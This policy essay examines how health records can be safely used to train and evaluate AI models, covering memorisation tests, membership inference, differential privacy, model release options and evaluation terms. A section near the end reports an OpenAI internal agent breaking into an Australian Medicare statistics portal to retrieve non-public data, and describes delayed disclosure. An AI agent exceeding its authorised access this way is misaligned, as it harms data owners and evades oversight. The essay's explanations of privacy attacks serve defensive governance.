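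The cases suggest that when a scheme uses people's records without asking them, someone outside the scheme needs to see each project before it starts, know accurately who will have access, and be able to stop it. Under Foresight's umbrella agreement, outsiders did not see each project before it started. With the Federated Data Platform, they did not know accurately who would have access, and DeepMind's review panel could not stop a project. The broader claim that oversight matters more than consent or security is probably too strong, because UK Biobank kept its volunteers through consent, and OpenSAFELY might not have won over GPs without its software.

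## Applying the lessons to AI training

An overseer can do little about a bad project once its output has left the trusted research environment. Researchers normally take out tables and graphs, which a trained checker can read. A developer with training access may want to take out a model, which is a file of numbers that a checker can't read in the same way. Foresight, the model trained on England's health records, has 243 million parameters. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management*, by Sun, Yao and colleagues, describes models with up to 2.4 billion parameters, trained on patient records from Taiwan and the United States.

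No single number in a model file describes a person, so a checker can't search the file for a patient the way they can search a table for a count of one. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* calls this a different type of risk from that of ordinary statistics, and says that checking models is still a job for specialists.

### What a model can remember

A model has *memorised* something about a patient if it can reproduce it only because that patient's record was in the training data. This can be hard to distinguish from sound medical inference. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, for whom a useful model should suggest tuberculosis. But if the model suggests it for a 36-year-old with only high blood pressure and knee pain,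 because one such patient in the training data had it, the model is revealing that patient's diagnosis.

*Membership inference* means working out from a trained model whether a given person's record was in its training data. This can harm the person even if the attacker learns nothing else. For example, if a developer trained a model only on records from an HIV clinic, anyone who finds out that a person's record was used also learns the diagnosis.

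The attack relies on models being more confident about records they were trained on. An attacker trains several imitation models on data they control, so they know which records each model was trained on. They compare the models' confidence on those records and on others, then look for the same pattern in the real model. According to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), the attack works well on models that have overfitted, which means they have learned their training examples too closely and do worse on new patients. Models trained on one small hospital's patients are therefore more exposed than models trained on millions of patients.

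### Models trained on coded records

In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) trained a model that works much like Foresight on the coded hospital records of 228,508 American patients. They then compared its performance on those patients with its performance on patients left out of the training data. A model that predicts well without memorising its training records should do equally well on both groups.

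Stibbe and colleagues first gave the model up to 400 tokens of a patient's history and asked for the next 100. It did at most 0.7 percentage points better on patients in its training data than on others. They then chose patients with depression and gave the model just enough of each history to single out that patient. It produced a depression diagnosis in 16.4% of attempts for training patients and 16.8% for the others, which suggests it was not revealing what it had seen. They concede that this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the diagnosis often came later in a patient's history than the model's continuations reached.

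For their best test, they added a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record before training a second model. The label has nothing to do with anyone's health, so a model can predict it better than chance only by memorising it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.549 for patients in its training data and 0.5 for everyone else. To confirm that the test could detect heavy memorisation, they overfitted another model to only 1,000 patients, and it scored 1.

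So the full-size model memorised some information about its patients, but very little. Foresight might memorise even less, because it has only about four parameters per patient. The model in this test had more than 200, and the overfitted one had nearly 50,000. This comparison is crude because memorisation also depends on how long training lasts. Sun and colleagues' largest model has about 500 parameters per patient, so population-scale data do not guarantee a low ratio.

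Tonekaboni and colleagues tested a different model trained on the same American dataset, and membership inference barely worked on it. When they gave the model only a patient's age, it never predicted a stigmatised condition with any confidence. When they gave it the first 50 codes in each record, it flagged 202 patients as having a mental health condition and was correct for 72% of them.

Much of that is probably ordinary prediction. In one case, the model predicted HIV after a blood test that often points to it. The researchers were more worried when it predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old whose prompt mentioned little except a history of falls. They suggest changing details such as the patient's age. If the prediction then disappears, that would imply that the model had memorised an individual's record. But heavy drinkers fall more often, and drinking varies with age, so the prediction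 could also disappear if the model had learned only a general pattern. The researchers also advise testing separately for leaks about patients with rare conditions, because these patients are the easiest to identify and a good average result can hide such leaks.

*Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* (2026) reaches a similarly reassuring conclusion, that such models preserve privacy.

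### Models trained on doctors' notes

The evidence on free text is much worse. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Llama 3 further on 10,000 inpatient records from a Connecticut health system, without removing identifiers. When they prompted it with text from those records, it reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected information, including 2,212 dates or ages and 901 names. Some of the names were probably doctors'.

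Removing names first would have prevented much of this, but not all. The researchers read 200 of the model's outputs and found 30 identifiers that their automatic detection tool had missed. They also found 98 other sensitive details, such as a history of drug use or a death in the family, that a standard tool isn't designed to remove.

Developers can't rely on stopping training early to prevent memorisation, either. In a related model, memorisation had risen sharply by the third or fourth pass through the records, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh. A hospital should assume that a language model trained on its notes contains some of them, although some of what such models repeat is harmless boilerplate, and an attacker would need part of a patient's notes to use as a prompt.

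Nemecek and Yun (2025), in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, found limited but measurable leakage from another clinical language model. Their study is preliminary, and its results are milder than Li and colleagues', but it addressed a different question. They tested whether an attacker could tell that a record had been used in training, rather than whether the model would recite it.

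### Differential privacy

A model that passes all of these tests may still be vulnerable to attacks developed later. *Differential privacy* offers a mathematical guarantee that holds against any attack, including ones not yet invented. During training, the developer limits how much any one record can change the model and adds random noise to each adjustment. Training would then be almost as likely to produce the same model without that record.

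Let M be the training method, D a set of records, D′ the same set without one person, and S any group of possible finished models. Training is differentially private if, for every such choice of D, D′ and S, and also with D and D′ swapped,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) is the privacy budget, and smaller values give more protection. Delta (δ) allows for a tiny chance that the guarantee fails. If δ is zero, seeing the model can multiply, by at most e^ε, the odds that someone's record was used.

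Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 1% chance that your record was in the training data, or odds of 1 to 99. With ε = 1, access to the model can multiply those odds by at most 2.72, which raises the probability to about 2.7%. With ε = 8, the maximum factor is 2,981, and the probability could rise to about 97%. The insurer might still learn almost nothing in practice, but a developer who advertises "differential privacy" with ε = 8 is promising very little.

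The guarantee reduces accuracy. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained from scratch with ε of at most 2. Google says it performs about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. In a health model, accuracy would probably fall most for people with rare diseases, because the method deliberately limits how much the model can learn from a handful of records.

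The definition of a record also matters. Google's guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not each person. If a developer trained a health model this way, a patient whose history filled four sequences would have weaker protection, with ε rising from 2 to 8. The average history in Stibbe and colleagues' data was 1,269 tokens long, and the longest, at 221,352 tokens, would fill 217 sequences. The sickest patients would have the least protection, so a data holder should insist on a guarantee for each patient.

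### Four things to do with a trained model

A data holder can choose how far the finished model may travel.

| Choice | Who can use the model | Can the data holder stop them later? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it inside | Approved researchers in the secure environment | Yes | Few patients benefit directly |
| Let outsiders query it | People the holder admits, through a service that logs their questions | Yes | Someone has to run the service and watch for attacks |
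| Release it after tests | Whoever receives the file | Only by enforcing a contract | The tests cover only known attacks |
| Release it freely | Anyone | No | Nobody can correct a mistake |

British research environments disagree about whether researchers may bring AI models in or take them out. In December 2025, UK LLC, which links health records to long-running studies, let researchers ask to bring models in but not to take them out (UK LLC, 2025). By May 2026 it had banned both, though it keeps the policy under review (UK LLC, 2026). UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* forbids sharing a model that could expose participants' data, which it treats as equivalent to sharing the data.

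Other environments are more willing to release models. According to HIC Services' *Disclosure control of AI/ML models*, the University of Dundee's environment can release a model after checking that the researcher understands the risks and that the model passes a technical review. Eastern England SDE (2026) has published a procedure for researchers who want to export a model. A developer refused by one environment might therefore get approval from another, so leaving the decision to each environment is a poor way to set national policy.

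Querying is probably the best compromise for a model that hospitals want to use on patients. A doctor would send a patient's history to the service and get back a risk of kidney failure, for example, without holding a copy of the model. The service could limit the number of questions and return a rounded percentage rather than a whole simulated future, which would give an attacker less information. Attacks would still be possible, since Tonekaboni and colleagues needed only prompts to run most of their tests. The service would also have to be available around the clock, which research environments aren't built for.

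Data holders may also be able to release a substitute for the real records. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* describes Delphi-2M, a model trained on about 400,000 UK Biobank participants. Its developers used it to generate 400,000 imaginary medical histories, then trained a second model on those alone. But if the first model had memorised a real participant's history, that history could appear among the imaginary ones, so the substitute needs testing too.

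### Tools and rules for checking models

Most of the British guidance comes from two publicly funded projects. GRAIMATTER (2022) made recommendations for research environments that want to release models, covering the period before a project starts, the work inside the environment and the release itself. More recently, *How to safely RELEASE-AI models*, by Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, divided the process into six phases, from design to release, and assigned responsibilities in each. Both rightly start well before the model exists, because a checker who first hears of a model when somebody asks to export it can only approve it or reject it and waste months of work.

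The other project, SACRO, helped pay for software that does part of the checking. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. Before training, the software warns researchers about settings that are likely to expose people. In a decision tree, for example, the usual default allows a branch that ends in a single patient, so the environment can set a higher minimum. It can also set limits for ε. After training, the software attacks the model by trying to infer membership or fill in a missing detail, then writes a report for the output checkers.

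Smith and colleagues make two points that any data holder should adopt. First, average risk is the wrong measure, because an attack that reliably exposes a few patients has succeeded. Checkers apply the same principle to tables when they look at each cell. Second, tests should assume an attacker stronger than any likely to exist, because nobody can control which attacks people use after release. Their software gives the simulated attacker the same division into training and test records that the researcher had, which a real attacker would almost never know. But they designed it mainly for fairly conventional models, and passing its tests would be weaker evidence that a large language model is safe to release.

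In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, issued an opinion on when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous under EU law. Taking account of all the means people are reasonably likely to use, it must be very unlikely that someone could extract training data about individuals from the model or obtain such data through queries, even by accident. Regulators must decide case by case, and developers must document their evidence.

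The opinion doesn't bind the UK, but it will matter to the health data access bodies that start issuing permits in 2029. It also leaves hard cases, such as whether a score of 0.549 on Stibbe and colleagues' label test is low enough, particularly as we can infer little from such a score about the most exposed patient.

### Should models leave at all?

medConfidential argues that findings should leave the secure environment but models should not, and cites the RECOVERY trial as support. The trial showed during the pandemic that a cheap steroid, dexamethasone, saved the lives of some patients with Covid-19. Doctors could read the result, argue with it and change their prescriptions, none of which they could do with a model stored as a file of several gigabytes. medConfidential says researchers should do the extra analysis to find out what their model has learned, which would take less computing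 than the training did.

Foresight's developers agree with part of this. Their slides, *Foresight*, state that the model and its predictions stay inside the environment under the original data agreement. medConfidential itself reported in 2025 that NHS England had refused every request to take the model out. The disagreement is about future use, because the developers look forward in their 2026 preprint to using such models in real time.

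The developers have the stronger argument in the long run. A model that weighs thousands of events in a patient's history can't always be reduced to a rule a doctor could remember, and forbidding its use would lose most of the benefit. But a hosted model that doctors query would provide that benefit without anyone taking the model file away. medConfidential's rule is also a sensible default until somebody runs and publishes the tests. Sam Smith of medConfidential told DESIblitz that Foresight "almost certainly has patient data embedded in it". Research on similar models suggests that this is too strong, but nobody has published a memorisation test of Foresight itself, so the public can't know whether he is right.

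### Opting out after training

When a patient opts out of an ordinary study, the data holder can leave their record out of the next extract, but a model already trained on the record still reflects it. More training on other data doesn't reliably remove it. Li and colleagues trained a medical language model further on exam questions and found that it kept up to 87% of the medical guideline text it had memorised.

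The reliable remedy is to delete the model and train it again without the data of people who have left. Training Foresight took only four days, so NHS England could repeat it every year. Testing each new version for safety before doctors relied on it would take more effort than the retraining. A company that had spent months training a much bigger model would resist, which is a reason to put the retraining schedule in the contract before work begins.

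A developer could also divide the records into 20 groups, train a separate model on each and average their predictions. If a patient opted out, only one of the 20 models would need retraining. Each model would learn from fewer people, so the system would probably be worse at rare diseases. Differential privacy limits how much any one patient's record can affect a model. But a patient who objects to a company profiting from their record may not care how little it contributed.

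None of these methods works on copies of the model that have already left the hospital. Hospitals therefore need to tell patients, before training starts, when the next version is due and whether anyone outside will hold a copy. The opt-out form could give a date: "If you opt out by 1 March, we will not use your record in this year's model." A hospital can keep that promise, but it can't keep a promise that patients can opt out at any time if the model has already left.

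If the original training was unlawful, the measures regulators can order include deleting the model, according to the European Data Protection Board's opinion. A developer that trains a model before settling the permissions therefore risks losing its whole investment in it.

### Limiting a general-purpose model to one purpose

Purpose limitation worked fairly well when each study produced one answer. But the Foresight model can estimate the risk of anything in its vocabulary of 40,000 tokens. Even if NHS England approved it only for predicting heart attacks, it could still predict alcoholism, pregnancy or early death.

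If the model stays on the data holder's computers, the holder can use software to restrict it to an approved purpose. A query service approved for predicting heart attacks can return a single number for that prediction and nothing else. If a hospital later wants to predict dementia, it applies for that use, and the independent advisers review the application as they would a new request for records. This gives the overseers a specific use to approve, which Foresight's umbrella agreement did not.

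Once a model file is released, only the licence limits its use. Researchers have adapted RETFound, a model trained on eye scans, to new diseases with fairly few examples, as intended. Someone could adapt a released health model for harmful purposes just as easily, perhaps to help an insurer avoid customers who are expensive to cover.

This problem is hardest when a company wants to use patients' notes to improve a general chatbot, because it can't list all the chatbot's uses, even in principle. The company could train a separate medical model and keep the general one away from the notes. If it won't, the hospital should probably not share them unless the patients have explicitly agreed. The surveys contain little evidence that people who accept medical research also accept the use of their notes to train a general chatbot.

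### Sharing the value

Older schemes mostly charged companies what it cost to supply the data. That may be fair for a study of side effects, but a company can sell a trained model for years. The Londoners who debated the question in 2020 wanted the NHS to share in the profits or products.

The share is hard to set. Suppose a company earns £100 million a year from a scan-reading product trained on the records of a million patients from 20 hospitals. A 2% royalty would bring in £2 million, or £100,000 per hospital. That would pay for a radiologist at some of them, but split among the patients it would be only £2 each, so there is little point in paying individuals. If the records are a small part of a general chatbot's training data, nobody can say what percentage would be fair.

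Free use of the product avoids the calculation. Moorfields negotiated free use with DeepMind, but it is worth little if the product doesn't reach routine use, as the hospital found. A hospital could also ask for a small fixed payment or for ownership of the trained model. Ownership would also let the hospital control queries to the model, its retraining and its use for new purposes. Companies that contribute most of the engineering will object to giving up ownership, and may well walk away if the model is large.

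Whatever the terms, the hospital has to settle them before training, while it can still withhold the records. It should also keep the people who negotiate the price separate from those who judge the application. Otherwise, the prospect of a royalty will make doubtful projects look better than they are.

### Tax, school and court records

Ministers also want AI developers to have more data from the rest of government. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised a National Data Library that would bring together existing research data programmes. In January 2025 the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government, recommended finding at least five important public datasets to open to AI researchers and companies. The library could eventually offer access to tax, school and court records.

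The technical lessons carry over almost unchanged. Training works the same way whether a token stands for a diagnosis or a tax code, and a model is most likely to memorise details about unusual people. In tax data these would include the very rich and the only large employer in a small town. The choice is still between keeping a model inside, hosting it for queries and releasing it, and it still needs to be made before training.

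The lessons about public acceptance need more adjustment, because taxpayers have no equivalent of GPs, who are legally responsible for their patients' records and have twice helped to stop a national collection. Taxpayers also can't withhold details of their income from the tax office the way patients might withhold an embarrassing symptom from a doctor, and a general right to opt out of tax research would leave gaps where the data matter most. Public acceptance would therefore have to depend more on independent scrutiny. The library would need a body like the GPs' representatives, including tax advisers, charities and members of the public, that can see each project and stop it.

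School records come from children, who didn't choose to provide them and will live with the consequences longest. In 2022, the Information Commissioner reprimanded the Department for Education because a screening company had used the department's database of up to 28 million learners to check ages for gambling firms, a purpose that nobody in a workshop would have approved.

medConfidential describes another case, a Scottish government survey that asked more than 130,000 pupils about subjects including bullying and, for older pupils, sex. The form told them that the council would not pass on their answers. Half of Scotland's 32 councils withdrew over consent and anonymity, and after the data were advertised to outside researchers, there was an outcry and the government deleted them. If a developer had already trained a model on the answers, deletion would not have been enough. For data like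 these, the original promise to the children should settle the matter, and a planner who wants to train models on future surveys should tell pupils and parents so on the form.

Unlike most sensitive data, many court records are already public. Few people read thousands of judgments and remember every name, but a model trained on them might. English law lets people leave many old convictions off job applications after a set time, and gives victims of sexual offences anonymity for life. A language model could repeat an old conviction years later, or help someone connect an anonymous victim with details in another case. The National Archives' Find Case Law service already lets people read judgments for free but requires a separate licence to analyse them in bulk by computer. The National Data Library could apply the same rule more widely by always requiring separate permission to train on records,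 even those that developers are allowed to read.

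## Applying the lessons to AI evaluation

A hospital that won't let a developer train on its records may still agree to test the developer's finished model on them and send back only the scores. This exposes far less than training does, but testing isn't automatically lawful. The Royal Free broke data protection law by handing over 1.6 million records for a test.

### Why testing is easier to justify

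A test doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model can't memorise the patient records used in it. If a patient opts out, the hospital leaves their record out of the next test, and nobody has to retrain the model.

An evaluation also has a much narrower purpose. Independent advisers can judge in advance whether it is worth finding out how many tumours a model misses, but they could hardly judge the value of Foresight's "single model for all diseases" that way. The answer also helps the hospital's own patients if the hospital is considering buying the product, because a model that works well on one hospital's equipment may not work well on another's. The Moorfields system had excellent results at first but did worse when researchers tested it on scans from another manufacturer's machines.

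Testing usually needs fewer records, too. Suppose a model detects about 90% of lung cancers, and a hospital wants to measure that rate to within three percentage points. The hospital would need records from roughly 400 patients with lung cancer, plus enough healthy patients to count false alarms. It would need more to check the model separately for each ethnic group, but still far fewer than a million.

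*Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) argues that test scores generally contain orders of magnitude less information than the parameter updates hospitals share when they train a model together. A test can also run without an internet connection, which makes it easier to establish exactly what information left the hospital.

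The hospital may take more of the risk than the developer and get less of the reward. A good score from a respected hospital helps the developer sell its product, so the developer should at least pay for the hospital's staff time. Public acceptance of testing is also partly a guess, because the main surveys asked people about training AI or developing digital tools instead.

### What can still go wrong

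Developers don't like handing over a model's weights (its parameters) because anyone who copies the file has the product. A copy could also reveal information about the patients whose records were used to train the model. Karargyris and colleagues leave that problem to the model's owner.

The developer may therefore offer to keep the model on its own servers and let the hospital use it over the internet through an API. But the hospital would then have to send its patients' records to the developer, which loses the main advantage of testing. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontiers Workshop Report 1* (2026) notes that institutional rules and privacy law stop many researchers from sending sensitive data to commercial APIs, and that the alternatives that comply are expensive. Some cloud companies sell versions that guarantee compliance with health privacy law. These may be good enough for some tests,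 but the hospital should treat using them as a disclosure of records and get approval.

Test records can also end up in later training data. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, Google DeepMind, 2026) compares this to a student seeing the exam questions in advance. The model's next score is too high, and patients' records have been used for training without anyone's permission.

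This can happen with good intentions, when a developer asks to see the cases its model got wrong. The Moorfields researchers fixed their system by retraining it on scans from the unfamiliar machine. They already had permission to train on the hospital's scans, but a developer with only evaluation access would have to apply for it. The hospital could instead describe the failures, for example "it misses small tumours on scans from older machines", and let the developer find similar scans elsewhere.

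### How a score can reveal a diagnosis

Suppose a hospital tests a cancer model on 200 patients, and it is right about 181 of them. One woman then opts out. The hospital repeats the test without her, and the model is right about 180 of 199, so it must have been right about her. Anyone who knows that the model predicted cancer for her now knows that she has it. If the number of correct answers had stayed at 181, the model must have been wrong about her, and the same person would know that she does not have cancer.

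The developer could know the prediction if it had got her scan from another source, and so could a relative who had run the scan through the product.

| How the hospital reports the scores | All 200 patients | Without the woman | Do the scores reveal her diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact counts | 181 of 200 | 180 of 199 | Yes |
| Whole percentages | 91% | 90% | Yes |
| Counts rounded to the nearest five | 180 of 200 | 180 of 200 | No |

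Rounding to whole percentages fails here because, if one patient has left, the only counts of correct predictions that fit both figures are 181 and then 180. Rounding counts to the nearest five, as OpenSAFELY does, works better but not always. If the model had been right about 183 patients and then 182, the hospital would have published 185 and then 180. When the model was right about the person who left, the published count drops like this for about one starting count in five.

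A developer could also keep the same set of patients and change the model. If it submits two models that differ only in their answer for one recognisable patient, the change in the score reveals which answer was right.

A hospital can prevent most of this by adapting the rules for checking tables:

- Keep the same test patients for a fixed period, then replace many at once. If someone opts out in the meantime, stop releasing scores until the next replacement.
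- Don't publish scores for two groups that differ by only a few people.
- Round the counts, calculate any percentages from the rounded counts, and withhold counts of seven or fewer. This includes the number of errors, because if a model is right about all 30 patients in a group, anyone with its predictions has 30 diagnoses.
- Limit how many models a developer can submit, and compare each new score with the earlier ones.
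- Never give the developer results for individual patients.

The hospital can also add random noise to the scores. Differential privacy reduces accuracy much less here than in training, because one patient can change the number of correct answers by at most one. With ε = 0.5, the standard method would change that number by two on average, which is one percentage point in a test of 200 patients and a hundredth of a point in a test of 20,000. But each score uses up some of the privacy budget, and ten scores would bring the total ε to 5, so the hospital still has to limit the number of tests.

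### MedPerf

MedPerf, a free platform from the non-profit MLCommons, lets many hospitals test the same models without pooling their records. This is called *federated evaluation*, and Karargyris and colleagues describe how it works:

1. A committee, which can include doctors, patients' representatives and regulators, picks a clinical problem and decides how to score the models.
2. Developers package their models so that they will run on any hospital's computers.
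3. Each hospital converts its own records to a common format.
4. The hospital downloads the models, checks that they are safe and runs them. Separate software compares the predictions with the diagnoses.
5. Staff look at the scores and decide whether to upload them.

The central server stores neither records nor models. In 2022 a brain tumour project used MedPerf to test 41 models at 32 hospitals on six continents. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, reports that one model in this work was 95% accurate at one institution and only 63% at another. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (2025) also found that the models' worst results exposed failures on particular kinds of data. An average across hospitals would hide these failures, so each hospital's score should be published, subject to the rules on small numbers.

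Early users of MedPerf complained about thin documentation, and administrators had to inspect datasets by hand before approving them. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) credits MedPerf with supporting security and audits, but points out that it only partly solves the problem of hospitals recording the same thing in different ways.

Hospitals should also watch for changes in how their data is used. For a follow-up to the brain tumour project, MLCommons connected MedPerf to software that trains models across hospitals. Researchers had good reasons for this, but a hospital that has approved only testing should ask for a new application before its data is used for training, even if both run on the same system.

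### Sealed hardware

Since August 2026, MedPerf has also been available on hardware that hides the records from the developer and the model from the hospital. This technique, called *confidential computing*, runs the test in a sealed part of the processor and keeps the memory encrypted. Before the records become available, the hardware proves cryptographically that it is running the approved code. According to Mitchell, Google, whose cloud hosts the system, can't see the records or the model either.

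Google DeepMind used similar technology that month to test one of its commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that the outside testers were AVERI, a non-profit, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The testers couldn't see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see their questions or the model's answers. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had tried PySyft in 2024, but only with a public model and public data.

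The Gemini test didn't involve patients' records, but it suggests that developers can let outsiders test their models while still protecting the weights. That removes one of their stronger reasons for offering only an API.

Sealed hardware has drawbacks for hospitals. In this version of MedPerf, the records go to Google's machines, which some patients will dislike even if Google can't read them. In the Gemini test, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so a sceptic might reasonably prefer someone else's machines. However, Google hired a security firm to assess the system in 2025, according to NCC Group's *Public Report*.

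A hospital that can't see the model's code can't check whether the code hides patients' details in the output, so someone both sides trust should inspect it before the test. The hardware doesn't prevent leakage through scores either. It would securely calculate scores of 181 out of 200 and 180 out of 199, but if the second test left out one patient, comparing the scores would reveal that patient's result.

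### Screening platforms and the AI Airlock

The NHS needs sealed hardware less if it runs the tests itself. In 2025 the government announced funding for AIR-SP, a shared cloud platform for trials of AI screening tools, so that each hospital trust wouldn't have to build its own system. The NHS could also use a shared platform to test competing products on the same patients, and the results would be much more useful to a hospital than each company's own figures.

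The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, runs a regulatory sandbox called the AI Airlock, in which the agency and developers try out AI devices together to find where the current rules work badly. Despite its name, the programme does not check what leaves a secure environment. According to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Building on the spirit of exploration*, developers first test a device in a virtual environment, using old de-identified records or synthetic data. They can then test it in a clinic under supervision, without affecting patients' care.

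This order would have helped the Royal Free, which used identifiable records from the start of its tests. Synthetic data can show whether an app crashes or sends an alert to the wrong phone, so the hospital could have saved real records for the questions that required them.

The second phase of the AI Airlock ran from April 2025 to spring 2026 and covered seven technologies, including software that writes clinical notes, according to MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026). The results are useful but limited as evidence about the products. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* isn't formal guidance, and the developers wrote the detailed case studies themselves.

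Digital Health's *MHRA secures £3.6m to expand AI regulatory sandbox* reports that the earlier pilot showed regulators need to keep monitoring products after they go on sale, in case performance changes or staff rely on them too much. The third phase, which opened for applications in October 2026, will concentrate on this. The government also accepted all 44 recommendations from a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). Monitoring after sale requires repeated evaluation access, because hospitals will have to rerun the test whenever the model or their patients change, and each repeat releases another score.

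### AI agents as users

Besides being tested on health data, AI models can act as agents that query the data and analyse the results for a researcher. The Five Safes checklist relies on users being people who can take a course, sign an agreement and lose their access if they break it, measures that mean little for an agent. An agent can also run thousands of queries overnight, enough to find pairs of tables that differ by one patient even if nobody asked it to look for them.

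OpenSAFELY's design would handle AI agents fairly well. An agent could write code using the dummy data, submit it under a named researcher's approval and never see a patient's record. The public log would record what it ran, though output checkers would need a limit on how much it could send them. An ordinary remote desktop is riskier, because an agent working through a researcher's account can read whatever that researcher can. UK Biobank has already had trouble with people borrowing colleagues' accounts.

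### The Medicare portal breach

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that on 19 June 2026, OpenAI was using an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

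OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September by emailing an inbox for public tip-offs. Staff didn't see the email until the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email.

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records, personal information or passwords. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

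The delay was 83 days from the breach, and at least 29 from when OpenAI knew about it. A British university that learns one of its researchers has exposed personal data normally has 72 hours to tell the Information Commissioner, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The comparison isn't exact, because the Medicare breach happened under Australian law and apparently didn't involve personal data. But OpenAI took nearly ten times as long, and Services Australia needed to know about the hole in its portal whether or not the agent had read anyone's record. UK Biobank announced its listings nine days after the tip-off, and its committee still thought the charity had responded too slowly.

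PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, and recommended that ministers consider compulsory reporting with a deadline. In November, ministers announced a new regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly". They plan to legislate in 2027.

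A deadline that starts when the company finds out would have dealt with only part of the delay, because OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice what its agent had done. For a company that never checked, the deadline might never start, so developers should also have to check their agents' logs within a fixed time. The agency apparently hadn't noticed the intrusion either, so the owners of health data can't leave detection to developers.

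### Terms for evaluators

A hospital or national data service could put these terms in every evaluation agreement:

| Term | Case that supports it |
|---|---|
| Settle the legal basis, and justify the number of records, before the test | The Royal Free did neither properly before sending 1.6 million records |
| Show each test to independent advisers who can stop it | Foresight went ahead under an umbrella agreement |
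| Announce the test, and leave out everyone who has opted out of research | Patients in 2021 had six weeks' notice and no letter |
| Run the model where the records are, and give the developer no copies | UK Biobank couldn't recover copies of its data |
| Don't train or adjust a model on test records without a new application | Moorfields' retraining on scans from the unfamiliar machine was a different use from testing |
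| Test on several hospitals' patients and machines | One brain tumour model fell from 95% to 63% |
| Round scores, limit repeat tests and check everything that leaves | OpenSAFELY does the same for tables |
| List everyone who can see records, and have an outsider audit the list | NHS England gave its advisers a false description of access to the Federated Data Platform |
| Give every person and agent a separate account, with a named person responsible for each agent | People at two Chinese hospitals used colleagues' logins to export UK Biobank data |
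| Publish the scores, including bad ones, by an agreed date | Ministers cited benefits of the Federated Data Platform that NHS England couldn't prove |
| Review agents' logs every day, and report incidents to a named contact within 24 hours of discovery | OpenAI took 83 days and wrote to a public inbox |

Developers will probably object most to publishing bad scores. A company could reasonably ask for a few months to fix a fault before publication, provided that the hospital can warn anyone already using the product. But if companies can keep bad scores unpublished, patients' records will in effect be used for advertising.

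The 24-hour deadline is stricter than data protection law, but the first report need only cover what happened and which system was involved. A hospital can also enforce these terms more easily than those of a training agreement, because a developer will need another test if it wants to sell an updated product but may not need the hospital again once it has a trained model.
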